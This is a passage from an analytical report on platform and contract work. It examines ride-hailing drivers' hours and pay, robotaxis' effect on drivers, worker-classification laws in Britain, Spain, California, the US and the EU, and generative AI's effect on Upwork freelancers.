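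| Tax records | All of 2023 | Americans with any platform income on a 1099 | 5.6 million, about 3% of the workforce |
| Uber | April–June 2025 | People worldwide who earned money through Uber | 8.8 million |

The two surveys suggest that platform work roughly doubled in a year and a half, but their questions differed, and both samples contained few platform workers. The newer estimate, that 1.6 percent of adults did platform work as their main job, is hard to compare with either because it is a share of all adults. About six in ten adults have a job, so that would be between 2.5 and 3 percent of workers.

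Uber's figure comes from UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*, which also reports that the company says it paid those 8.8 million people $20.8 billion, including tips. That is about $2,400 each for three months, or $180 a week before car expenses. If all of them had worked full time, they would have earned about $4.50 an hour. Even though some live in low-wage countries, a large share must have worked few hours or only part of the quarter.

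A company's count of its workers includes anyone who took even one trip in the period, and different companies' counts overlap. Someone who drives for Uber and Lyft and delivers for DoorDash appears in three companies' totals but only once in the tax data.

About 833,000 Americans drove for Uber in a year, but the economist Lawrence Mishel estimated that together they did the work of about 90,000 full-time employees, or 0.07 percent of the national total. They typically drove 17 hours a week for about three months, or some 220 hours a year each, compared with 2,080 for a full-time job. Mishel's estimate appears in *Uber and the Labor Market* (2018), published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to trade unions.

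### Hours, turnover and pay after expenses

The most detailed published evidence on hours comes from Uber's records. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.9 million US drivers between January 2015 and March 2017. In weeks when they drove, they averaged 17 hours and earned about $21 an hour before expenses. Six months after starting, 68 percent had stopped driving. Two of the researchers worked for Uber, but the high turnover is unflattering to the company.

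Uber's more recent figures look similar. Worldwide, 61 percent of drivers and couriers use the app for less than 20 hours a week and 85 percent for less than 40, according to Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), a policy paper on driverless cars. Some may also use rival apps, and Uber can't see those hours.

Most drivers therefore work part-time, but those who work longer hours may provide most of the trips. If the 61 percent average 8 hours a week, the next 24 percent average 30, and the remaining 15 percent average 50, the first group supplies a quarter of all hours and the last group supplies nearly two-fifths. Uber passengers have a good chance of riding with someone who drives for a living, which may be why many of them believe such jobs have become common.

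Estimates of hourly pay depend on which hours and costs are included. Suppose a driver is online for 20 hours in a week and receives $420, including tips. She spends 12 of those hours with a passenger or on the way to one. She also drives 320 miles, at a cost of 30 cents a mile in fuel, repairs and lost resale value.

- Per hour on a trip or driving to one, she earns $35.
- Per hour online, she earns $21.
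- After $96 in car costs, that falls to $16.20.
- After self-employment tax, it is a little under $14.

All four numbers are for the same week. A company that wants to recruit drivers has good reason to advertise the first, while anyone comparing her pay with an employee's wage needs something near the last. Researchers also have to choose which measure to use. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), a study of Lyft drivers, measures earnings per active driving hour and separately tracks how much of their online time drivers spend on trips.

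Mishel estimated Uber drivers' pay at $11.77 an hour after the company's fees and vehicle costs. To compare it with an employee's wage, he also subtracted the extra payroll tax that self-employed people pay and the cost of a modest benefits package, which left $9.21. Subtracting benefits makes sense for drivers who live on this income, but less so for the many who already have health insurance through a weekday job.

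### What flexibility is worth

Drivers who earn so little per hour may still gain from the work if they can do it at times when they would otherwise earn nothing. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) estimates this gain from hourly records of Uber drivers' work and earnings. It uses when drivers chose to work, and what driving paid at that time, to infer the lowest pay each driver would accept in each hour of the week. The driver's surplus is actual earnings minus this minimum.

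A parent might drive for $12 an hour on a Tuesday morning but want $60 when the children are home. The lowest pay drivers would accept also changed from week to week, as people fell ill or had visitors. Chen and colleagues calculated that drivers received more than twice the surplus they would get in less flexible arrangements, and that they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work inflexible schedules at the same pay.

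This is good evidence that many drivers value choosing their hours. But the drivers in the data had already picked a job with flexible hours, so the estimate doesn't apply to people in general. It also compares flexible and inflexible work at the same pay, so it doesn't show whether a driver would give up the app for a scheduled job with higher pay and health insurance, which is closer to what critics have in mind. One of the researchers had worked for Uber.

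### The dispute over pay and dependence

David Weil, who studied outsourcing in *The Fissured Workplace*, thinks the companies have used flexibility as an excuse. According to *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility* (Weil, 2026), the belief that their model benefits drivers rests "almost entirely on the power of storytelling", and the real beneficiaries are Uber and Lyft. The value drivers place on flexibility doesn't justify every other feature of the job, because a company could let people choose their hours and still guarantee them minimum pay for each hour.

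Much of the criticism is about who sets the price. An independent plumber quotes his own rates, but a ride-hailing driver can usually only accept or decline the company's offer, without knowing what it offered to others. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal argued from several years of fieldwork among drivers that companies use the data they collect to pay people differently for the same work. For example, a company could keep sending low offers to a driver who tends to accept them. Interviews can show that drivers get different and unpredictable pay, but proving that a company exploits individual drivers' habits would require its internal data.

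The evidence on the company's share of fares is firmer. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, based on records from an earnings-tracking app for drivers, shows that the median platform fee on a ride rose 19 percent nationwide in the two years to mid-2026, to $3.54. The fee also grew as a share of the fare. Gridwise's users aren't a random sample, but we would expect this pattern if drivers had little bargaining power.

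All of this is worse for drivers who depend on the platform for their income. A nurse who drives on Saturdays can delete the app if the offers get too low, but a man who borrowed money to buy a car for Uber and has no other income can't easily do so. In Britain, the MP Frank Field found drivers who felt forced to work very long hours, sometimes over 70 a week, to make a basic living.

The companies reply that most drivers are more like the nurse. Uber also points out that drivers weigh their time against what they could earn, and that many log off when demand drops. The consultancy AlphaBeta estimated in a report on Uber in Australia that 1.2 million Australians, including students, parents and carers, wanted more flexible work, and that many such people could not work at all without it. This shows a demand for flexible hours, which regular part-time jobs could also meet if employers offered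 such hours.

Both sides can be right about different drivers. High turnover and short hours suggest that most people use the apps for temporary extra income and leave when the pay isn't worth it. The harm that critics describe falls mainly on the minority who work long hours, who may do a large part of the driving. The next section discusses whether the law should treat any drivers as employees.

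### What platforms add to employment

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms raise net employment only by giving work to people who would otherwise have none. Side income for people who already have jobs doesn't add to net employment, and platforms may instead take work from existing taxi and courier firms.

Moving work to a platform can add platform workers without raising employment, and can even reduce it. Suppose a pizzeria employs one driver for 30 hours a week, then hands its deliveries to an app, where six couriers each work five hours a week. Five of them have other jobs, and the sixth is a student with no other work. If the old driver can't find another job, the number of employed people stays the same, because the student gained a job and the driver lost one. If the sixth courier had also had another job, employment would have fallen by one.

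Ride-hailing spread across American cities over several years, so researchers can compare places before and after it arrived. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) used administrative tax data to follow taxi and limousine workers. The industry had around 200,000 workers until 2013, about 800,000 by 2016 and over 1.2 million by 2019, according to *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*, NBER's summary of the study. Over the same period, Uber expanded from a few large cities to 330 metropolitan areas.

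Taxis had never employed nearly that many people, so most of the driving must have been new work. But the drivers were not necessarily newly employed, since new entrants were increasingly likely to combine driving with wages from another job. Even if all of the extra million had been out of work before, they would account for only about 7 percent of the 13.6 million rise in US employment between 2013 and 2019.

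Abraham and colleagues found that after ride-hailing came to a city, low-earning existing taxi drivers left the industry at a higher rate, while high earners mostly stayed. Both groups lost earnings in cities that had never limited the number of taxis. The losses were smaller or absent in cities that had a limit, possibly because drivers there often rented their permits, and permit owners may have absorbed part of the loss by lowering rents.

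*Drivers of Disruption?* (2018), an earlier study by Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey, also compared cities that Uber entered at different times. Taxi drivers' earnings fell by up to 10 percent relative to those in cities Uber had not yet entered, but there was little sign that the drivers worked less. The two studies used different data, so their agreement on earnings makes that result more credible. Neither provides evidence that ride-hailing destroyed as many driving jobs as it created, or that it caused most of the growth in employment.

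Apps replaced the dispatcher and the driver's knowledge of the streets, so almost anyone with a car could do the work. In this industry, software increased contract work by making a job easier to enter, not by eliminating regular jobs and leaving people with no other work.

### Robotaxis

The industry's next technology replaces the driver. Oh reported for Sherwood News that Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 a week by March 2026. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

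Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 71,000 a day. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of robotaxi fleets, cites a figure of more than 713,000 trips a day for Uber and Lyft together in New York City in December 2025. Waymo's entire business is therefore about a tenth the size of human-driven ride-hailing in that one city.

It's also unclear how fast Waymo is growing. In November the company still described its volume as "over half a million trips each week", much as it had in March, although its weekly driverless miles had risen by about 50 percent since the second quarter, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. "Over half a million" is a minimum, so it may hide some growth. But miles are a poor guide to how much work the cars take from drivers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) shows that in California,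 where Waymo must report its activity to the state regulator, its cars drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. The cars drove almost half of those miles without a passenger. Ridership recovered to a record 1.53 million rides in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

Waymo concentrates its cars in a few places, so drivers there should notice them first. The table shows its estimated fleets beside two measures from Gridwise's data. The fleet estimates come from Bloomberg's reporting, as listed in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), and the pay figures come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*.

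| City | Waymo cars, September 2026 | Drivers' hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Platform's share of the fare, mid-2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | −6.9% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | −4.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | over 500 | −3.8% | −12.9% |
| Austin | over 300 | −5.3% | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | over 200 | not reported | −28.7% |
| US comparison | | +1.0% | +6.9% |

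*The last column shows the percentage change in the median fee rate, not percentage points.*

Hourly pay fell in all four robotaxi cities with data while it rose slightly nationwide. San Francisco, with the most robotaxis, had the largest fall, but pay fell more in Austin than in Los Angeles or Phoenix, which had larger fleets. Uber and Lyft were also cutting the incentives they pay drivers, heavily in some of the robotaxi cities, and The Rideshare Guy points out that companies can pay less when they have plenty of drivers. A later comparison by Gridwise (2026), with data up to the end of 2025, found trips per hour falling nearly twice as fast in five robotaxi cities as nationwide, and hourly pay falling in three of the five while it rose nationwide. Gridwise cautions that its comparisons can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other local influences.

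By 2026 the platforms seem to have responded by taking less from each ride. In San Francisco, the median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 while the price to passengers stayed at $16.95, and drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter than two years earlier. Their hourly pay may not have recovered, though, because quarterly earnings per driver can also rise when casual drivers leave and those who remain work longer hours. In Los Angeles, where the platforms barely cut their share, drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). In Atlanta, a drivers' union blames Waymo for lower pay, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026), but the evidence there is mostly the drivers' own experience.

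Uber acknowledges in a policy paper that drivers' hourly earnings and the share of time they spent on trips both fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2025. It says one driverless car in California does the work of about four drivers, because the car is online most of the day and most drivers work part-time. Uber warns that driverless cars could mean "less work for many drivers over the long term", and it does not expect new jobs in maintenance and remote operations to absorb most of these drivers.

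Uber's proposed solution is a network that combines human drivers with driverless cars. It says that in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where passengers could get either through its app, trips are up and earnings have "stayed consistent". The paper gives no numbers for this, and Gridwise's figures for Austin and Phoenix show falling hourly pay, at least up to July 2025. Uber also has a commercial interest in the argument. *Ubers helomvändning* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Uber has been working with American unions for rules that would require platforms to mix human drivers with driverless cars. Such rules would hamper a rival like Waymo that needs no drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) reports that Waymo plans to end its exclusive partnership with Uber in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028.

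If each car does the work of four mostly part-time drivers, Waymo's 4,000 cars do the work of about 16,000 drivers, and 20,000 cars would do the work of 80,000, or about 7 percent of the 1.2 million people who worked in the industry in 2019. The ratio may be lower outside California. Cheaper rides could eventually increase demand, but driverless rides aren't cheaper yet. Waymo cost about 13 percent more than Uber in one San Francisco price comparison, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) also argues that platforms with human drivers remain more profitable and adaptable for now.

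Removing the driver also creates some jobs. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), George Washington University researcher Leah Kaplan describes the driver's work as split among remote operators, customer support staff and maintenance crews. Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars about four times for every 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026. Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to Landymore's *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (2026).

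Depot workers generally have shifts and an employer, although the employer may be a contract firm. So in ride-hailing, automation is starting to reduce independent contracting, the opposite of the trend the 94 percent figure was supposed to show. This will have little effect on the unemployment rate at first, because drivers who lose weekend fares or work longer hours for the same income mostly still count as employed.

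## How laws and taxes move workers between categories

Ride and delivery apps work in much the same way in London, San Francisco and Madrid, but the law classifies the people who work through them differently. An Uber driver in London is a "worker" under British employment law, with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay, but is self-employed for tax purposes. In San Francisco, the same driver would be an independent contractor under a measure that California voters approved in 2020. In Madrid, Spanish law presumes that someone who delivers food for an app is an employee.

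In Britain, Spain and California, the number of people in non-standard work arrangements rose or fell sharply within a few years of a change in law, tax or emergency support. If such shifts can happen without new technology, a rising share of contract work is weak evidence of automation.

### Britain: self-employment up, then down

For a few years, Britain came close to the situation Yang described. Employment there rose by about 1.1 million between the first quarter of 2008 and the second quarter of 2014, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Self-employed people made up about 730,000 of the increase, or two-thirds.

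Yet self-employment's share of all work rose by only about 2 percentage points, from 13 to 15 percent. As with the 94 percent figure, the result looks dramatic because growth was slow: employment in 2008 was 27 times the number of jobs added. By the end of 2019 employment had grown by about 3.2 million since early 2008, and the self-employed accounted for a little over a third of that. (British self-employment isn't the same as alternative work. It includes shopkeepers and leaves out agency temps.)

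British taxes gave people a reason to be self-employed. If a client spent £30,000 on a year of an employee's work in 2019–20, about £7,800 of it went to income tax and National Insurance, the social security contribution that employers and employees both pay. If the client paid a self-employed person instead, about £5,600 went to these taxes. The client and the worker could share the saving of about £2,200, but the worker gave up sick pay, paid holidays and an employer's pension contribution.

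Britain's tax advantage for the self-employed was much older than 2008 and widened only slightly in 2011, so it better explains why the country had many self-employed people than why their number rose after 2008. The ONS found that the increase came mostly from fewer people leaving self-employment, not from more people starting. Average income from self-employment also fell by about a fifth after 2008–09. It seems that people held on to weak businesses because jobs were scarce, and that older people kept working. In March 2017 the government proposed to narrow the tax gap by raising the self-employed rate, but dropped the plan within a week.

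Some contractors cut their tax further by setting up a company, which billed the client and paid them partly in dividends. Since 2000, rules known as IR35 have required such people to pay roughly the same tax as employees if they would have been employees of the client without the company in between. For years contractors judged for themselves whether the rules applied, and many decided they didn't. The government made public bodies responsible for that decision in 2017, and larger private firms in April 2021. Several big banks responded by refusing to hire through personal companies.

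Many of these contractors moved to an "umbrella company", which employs them, sends them to the client and deducts tax from their pay. An IT contractor could keep doing the same project at the same desk, but a survey that had counted him as self-employed would now count him as an employee. Under American definitions, he would have moved from one kind of alternative work to another.

The pandemic had a larger effect. Self-employment fell from about 5 million at the end of 2019 to about 4.3 million in early 2021, mostly before the private-sector tax change took effect, and by 2025 it had not returned to its peak. Some of the fall was lost work, since lockdowns stopped many musicians, taxi drivers and hairdressers from earning. But the emergency schemes also treated employees and the self-employed differently. Employees on a payroll could get 80 percent of their wages while on furlough. The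 grants for the self-employed excluded people who had started recently, had profits above £50,000 or got less than half their income from self-employment. The owner of a one-person company could claim furlough only on the salary the company paid her, so she had a new reason to think of herself as an employee. The ONS found that many people who moved from self-employed to employee in its survey during 2020 had not changed jobs.

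### Spain: from temporary to permanent contracts

For decades Spain had one of the highest rates of temporary employment in Europe. Most of its temporary workers had a direct contract with their employer, so they were contingent but not in alternative arrangements. Spain's experience is therefore relevant to the news stories that described the 94 percent as temporary jobs.

In December 2021, the government adopted a reform that abolished the most common type of temporary contract, which tied a worker to a particular project or service. Employers could still hire temporarily to replace an absent worker or to cover a surge in demand, generally for up to six months, or a year if a sector agreement allowed it. Companies now faced a fine for each worker wrongly hired on a temporary contract, instead of a single fine regardless of the number of workers. The main limits took effect at the end of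 March 2022.

About 25 percent of employees in Spain had temporary contracts in the last quarter of 2021, according to the country's National Statistics Institute. The share fell to about 18 percent a year later and about 16 percent by the end of 2024. In the first year, permanent employment rose by about 1.5 million while total employment rose by only about 0.3 million. Permanent jobs thus accounted for roughly 500 percent of net growth, mostly because employers switched from temporary to permanent contracts. The recovery from the pandemic probably doesn't explain the change, because the temporary share rose during the previous recovery, after 2013.

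Critics say many of the new contracts are permanent only in name. Some employers dismiss permanent recruits during the trial period. Others use the *fijo-discontinuo* contract, which is permanent but covers only part of the year. A waiter at a beach hotel in Mallorca might work from April to October, go home without pay, and have the right to return the next spring. Spain's registered unemployment count excludes him in winter even if he has signed on, because he still has a contract. The household survey counts him as unemployed if he is looking for work and could start. Critics have accused the government of making the unemployment figures look better, but this exclusion is older than the reform.

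Economists at the Spanish research foundation Fedea have argued that we should judge stability by how long jobs last, not by the type of contract, and that stability improved much less than the fall in the temporary share suggests. Permanent employees have become more likely to lose or leave their jobs, but this would happen even if the reform helped everyone it affected. Suppose 75 of 100 employees are permanent and 5 percent of them leave each year, while 25 are temporary and 60 percent of them leave. The law then makes ten of the temporary jobs permanent, and only 40 percent of the people in those jobs leave each year. The rate for permanent employees rises from 5 to about 9 percent, yet total departures fall from about 19 a year to 17. Turnover among all employees is therefore a fairer test, and it suggests that the reform may have made work somewhat more secure, but by far less than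 the 9-point fall in the temporary share implies.

### California: a presumption of employment

California tried to reduce independent contracting directly. Its law AB5, which took effect in January 2020, presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company can prove three things. This is known as the ABC test:

- **A:** the company doesn't control how the person does the work.
- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business.
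- **C:** the person regularly runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A plumber who fixes a leak at a bakery passes all three parts. A cake decorator who works for the bakery from home and sets her own hours fails part B, because decorating cakes is part of the bakery's business. A ride-hailing driver appears to fail it too, although Uber argued that its business was technology, not transport.

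In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees, but an appeal delayed the order. That November, voters approved Proposition 22, which the platform companies had sponsored. It classified app-based drivers and couriers as contractors but gave them some benefits, including guaranteed minimum earnings for time spent on trips. The California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. AB5 therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if ride-hailing companies had to employ their drivers. Lawmakers also exempted many professions from AB5, some at the start and others, including many writers and musicians, later in 2020.

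The best-known estimates of AB5's effects on other occupations come from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours free markets. *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* (Palagashvili, Suarez and colleagues, 2024) uses difference-in-differences, which here means comparing the change in the occupations AB5 covered in California with the change in the same occupations in other states (Palagashvili, 2024, presentation). For example, if the number of self-employed people in an occupation fell by 15 percent in California after the law and by 5 percent in other states, the estimated effect of the law would be the 10-point difference, on the assumption that the number would have fallen by 5 percent in California anyway.

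SHRM's *California misclassification law hurt employment* reports that in occupations without an exemption from the law, self-employment fell by 10.5 percent on average and total employment by 4.4 percent. The falls were larger in occupations with more self-employed workers. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the number of employees rose, as it should have if companies had turned their contractors into employees.

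The main objection is that the pandemic began about ten weeks after the law took effect, and California kept many businesses closed longer than most states did. Difference-in-differences gives the effect of the law only if California's occupations would otherwise have followed the same path as those elsewhere, which was doubtful in 2020. Mercatus Center's *The Impact of ABC Tests on Labor Markets* later acknowledged this limit, describing the 2024 study as one that found declines "without causal estimates".

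The size of the fall in total employment is another reason for doubt. Lost self-employment alone could have cut total employment by 4.4 percent only if about 42 percent of the people in these occupations had been self-employed, compared with around a tenth of all American workers. This is a rough check, because the two averages may weight occupations differently, but it suggests that many employee jobs disappeared too. A law against misclassifying contractors could cause that if firms that relied on contractors shrank and laid off staff, but the pandemic is a simpler explanation.

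Palagashvili's presentation also covers a broader study of states that adopted ABC tests. Some of the analysis excludes the pandemic and the financial crisis. Self-employment fell by 4 to 9 percent in the first two years. The estimated long-run decline was about 3 percent and was not statistically significant. Palagashvili was investigating whether later exemptions and court rulings had weakened the tests. These results fit the view that strict tests reduce contracting at first and that firms and lawmakers then find ways around them.

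Even if the 10.5 percent figure is right, AB5 would have changed national employment figures only a little. California has about one in nine American workers, so it probably had around 1.4 million of the country's 11.9 million independent contractors. A 10.5 percent cut in that whole group, including exempt workers, would be about 145,000 people. That is less than 0.1 percent of national employment, but 1.7 percent of net US job growth between 2017 and 2023. One state's law can therefore noticeably change a statistic like the 94 percent figure, which is a share of net job growth.

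### The new federal test in the United States

California's test applies to state law. The federal minimum wage and overtime rules come from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which covers employees but not independent contractors. The act doesn't define the difference well, so courts ask whether, as a matter of "economic reality," a worker depends on a company for work or is in business for herself.

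The approach comes from Supreme Court cases of the 1940s. In a 1947 case, the Court held that men who unloaded coal were employees because they had simple tools and could earn more only by working more. The truck drivers who hauled it were contractors because they owned their trucks, hired their own helpers and could make a profit or loss depending on how well they managed. The Court considered control, investment, skill, how permanent the work was and the chance of profit or loss, and said no single factor was decisive.

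Since then the disagreement has mostly been about how much weight each factor deserves, and recent administrations have changed the weighting repeatedly. A 2021 rule from the end of Donald Trump's first term emphasised two factors. In 2024 the Biden administration replaced it with a six-factor test that gave no factor more weight in advance. Littler's *U.S. Department of Labor Finalizes Independent Contractor Regulation* describes the test as a significant departure.

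On 19 November 2026 the Labor Department released a final rule that rescinds the 2024 test and largely restores the one from 2021. It appeared in the Federal Register four days later and takes effect on 22 January 2027, which leaves time for court challenges, as Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) points out. The rule gives the most weight to two "core" factors, the company's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss, according to a law firm's analysis in WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026). Skill, permanence and whether the work is part of an integrated production process still matter, but the core factors generally outweigh them.

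The rule leaves the status of some drivers unclear. An Uber driver chooses when to work and can also drive for Lyft, which suggests that she is a contractor. But she can't set her fares, and she raises her income mostly by working longer, as an employee does. Someone who owns three cars and hires other people to drive them has a much stronger claim to be running a business.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the main business lobby, welcomed the change and said clearer rules would let companies hire contractors with confidence. The Labor Department estimated in its February proposal, *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), that the rule would add between 250,000 and 750,000 independent contractors, with a central figure of 500,000. The department assumed that nearly all of them would be new to the labour force and that few employees would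 become contractors.

That assumption rests heavily on the Mercatus study of AB5. The department reasoned that because California's stricter law had reduced contracting without increasing employee jobs, a looser rule would add contractors without reducing employee jobs. But if the study can't separate the effects of AB5 from those of the pandemic, it can't support that inference. The department also argued that it knew of no large wave of reclassification after the 2021 rule, though that rule had little time to cause one because the Biden administration tried to withdraw it within months.

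The practical change may also be small. The U.S. Department of Labor had stopped using the 2024 test in its own investigations before it proposed the new rule, and it says the new test is no more permissive than the approach it was already using. It also says the final rule leaves tax law unchanged and doesn't override state laws, so California's ABC test still applies there. Companies may hesitate to reorganise their workforce around a rule that the next administration could reverse, and the law firm's lawyers expect such reversals to continue.

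If the department's estimate is right, however, the regulation would have a large effect on contractors' share of net job growth. Household employment fell by about 123,000 in the year to November 2026. If the regulation had added 500,000 contractors to employment that year and nothing else had changed, employment would have risen by 377,000, and contractors would have made up 133 percent of the growth. All net job growth would then have been in contract work because of the regulation.

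Reclassifying workers would affect each data source differently. If a delivery company changed 1,000 of its drivers from employees to contractors, the government's payroll survey would show 1,000 fewer jobs, while its household survey would show the same number of people at work. Tax records would show 1,000 more people with contract income, assuming the company also changed how it reported their pay. The occasional survey of work arrangements would show a change only if the drivers described themselves as contractors, and many contractors don't.

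### The European directive on platform work

The European Union is moving in the opposite direction from the US government. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) sets minimum standards for people who work through digital platforms. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also regulates the software that assigns and evaluates work. For example, only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.

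Each member state must write the EU's platform work directive into its own law, and has a good deal of freedom in how it does so. The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, contained a single presumption of employment for the whole EU. The final text requires each country to create its own presumption to fit its own concept of employment, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the platform work directive* (2025). Couriers for the same app could therefore be employees in one country and self-employed in the next.

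Only four of the 27 EU member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline to implement the law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by the day before the deadline.

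Until a country passes a law to implement the directive, a courier there can't rely on the directive itself in a dispute with a private company. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains that, under EU case law, an overdue directive binds only the state. It gives France as the clearest example, because French law presumes that registered platform workers are independent, and the labour minister has conceded that a new law is unlikely before the presidential election in April 2027. The Commission can take late governments to court, but it has taken about a year and a half on average to deal with such cases. We shouldn't expect a visible effect on employment statistics across the EU before 2028.

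The EU directive could eventually turn many self-employed workers into employees. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of them as self-employed (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). That would be 8.6 million people, or about 4 percent of the EU's roughly 200 million workers. But many of the 43 million have another main job, and most statistics on self-employment count only main jobs. In 2021 the Commission forecast that its proposal would make between 1.7 and 4.1 million people employees. That proposal was stricter than the final directive because it applied a single presumption of employment across the EU.

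Official sources may also classify the same courier differently. The directive's presumption of employment doesn't extend to tax, criminal or social security proceedings, according to Mondaq's *New EU directive impacting digital platforms and individuals working for them*. Unless national law extends the presumption to tax, a courier could win the minimum wage in a labour court and still appear in the tax records as self-employed, as London's Uber drivers do.

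Platforms can respond by hiring fewer people, and some who work only a few hours a week may lose the work altogether. Platforms can also pay other companies to employ the couriers. German unions fear this, and want a law that would make platforms employ couriers directly, like the one Germany imposed on its meat industry. Without such a law, a self-employed courier might become the employee of a small subcontractor that serves only the app he already worked for. Official figures would then count him as an employee instead of self-employed, but in American terms he would be close to a contract-firm worker.

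## Online freelancing since generative AI

Unlike couriers and drivers, translators and logo designers can work from anywhere, but software can now compete for the same work. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, came into wide use in 2022. Most research on its effect on freelancers uses data from Upwork, an online marketplace where businesses post projects and people around the world bid for them. Upwork's clients now ask for less writing and translation, while video and AI work have grown as a share of demand. Clients have also spent less in total over the past year.

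Suppose a furniture shop employs a copywriter and also pays an Upwork freelancer to write product descriptions. Once ChatGPT can write them well enough, the shop can stop posting these projects without dismissing anyone or giving notice. The staff copywriter also deals with suppliers and plans the catalogue, so the shop may keep her and change her tasks. Xiang Hui, a business school professor who studies Upwork, said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) that "there is little friction in this marketplace" and that one would therefore expect a new technology to have a more immediate effect there. Upwork also keeps a dated record of every contract, so researchers can detect changes within months.

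### The first year after ChatGPT

Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou produced the best-known early estimate, which they summarise in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. They used difference-in-differences to compare freelancers who work mainly with text, such as copyeditors and proofreaders, with freelancers in fields such as data entry and video editing, where they expected the early tools to have little effect. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the text freelancers' monthly contracts fell by about 2 percent and their earnings by about 5 percent relative to the others.

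The researchers repeated the comparison for graphic designers after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in early 2022, and found declines of the same size. This makes the result more convincing, because a general slump in freelancing after the pandemic would not have hit designers when image tools appeared and copyeditors when ChatGPT did. The data cover only six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing when the data ended.

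Demirci and colleagues counted the jobs clients posted rather than the work freelancers won. They analysed 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Listings for writing, coding and other jobs that are easy to automate fell by 21 percent relative to jobs that need more manual work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) puts the fall for image creation at 17 percent. These falls are much larger than Hui's 2 percent, but many postings never lead to a hire, and the two teams classed different jobs as exposed to AI.

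*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research finding that translators' earnings fell after ChatGPT's release, while web developers completed more tasks and earned more. The developers' gains may not have lasted. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, web development's share of Upwork postings fell by 2 percentage points, the largest drop of any category.

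### Whether skill still protects freelancers

Hui and his co-authors found that, within the same occupation, freelancers with better client feedback and longer records lost more contracts and earnings than others. They suggest that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra. The evidence that better freelancers lost more isn't strong, however. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper on how freelancers lose skills to AI, calls it "suggestive", and the 2025 review notes that the effects on high-quality workers were not always statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that a good record did not protect freelancers.

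In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tested the idea with a larger dataset covering a longer period. Suppose one translator has a law degree and 200 good reviews and charges $60 an hour, while another has neither and charges $20. A client who needs a contract translated may choose the cheaper one if they think both will run it through the same AI system and tidy the result. Economists call it commoditisation when buyers start to treat different people's work as interchangeable.

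Researchers followed 49,610 freelancers who had won at least one Upwork contract in 2022 and who together completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. The researchers scored each freelancer's field by the share of its tasks that a language model could help finish in half the time, from 0.02 for photography to 0.80 for legal translation. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed field fell by 7 percent relative to a field with no exposure. The gap was 9.6 percent in the last four quarters, so the effect was still growing more than three years after the release.

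Siddiq and Zhang then built a statistical model for each quarter that predicted a freelancer's contracts from her self-description, her education and past jobs, her reputation on the platform, and her hourly rate. In the most exposed field, the contribution of the first three to predicted demand fell by 7.8 percent, while that of the hourly rate rose by 1.1 percent.

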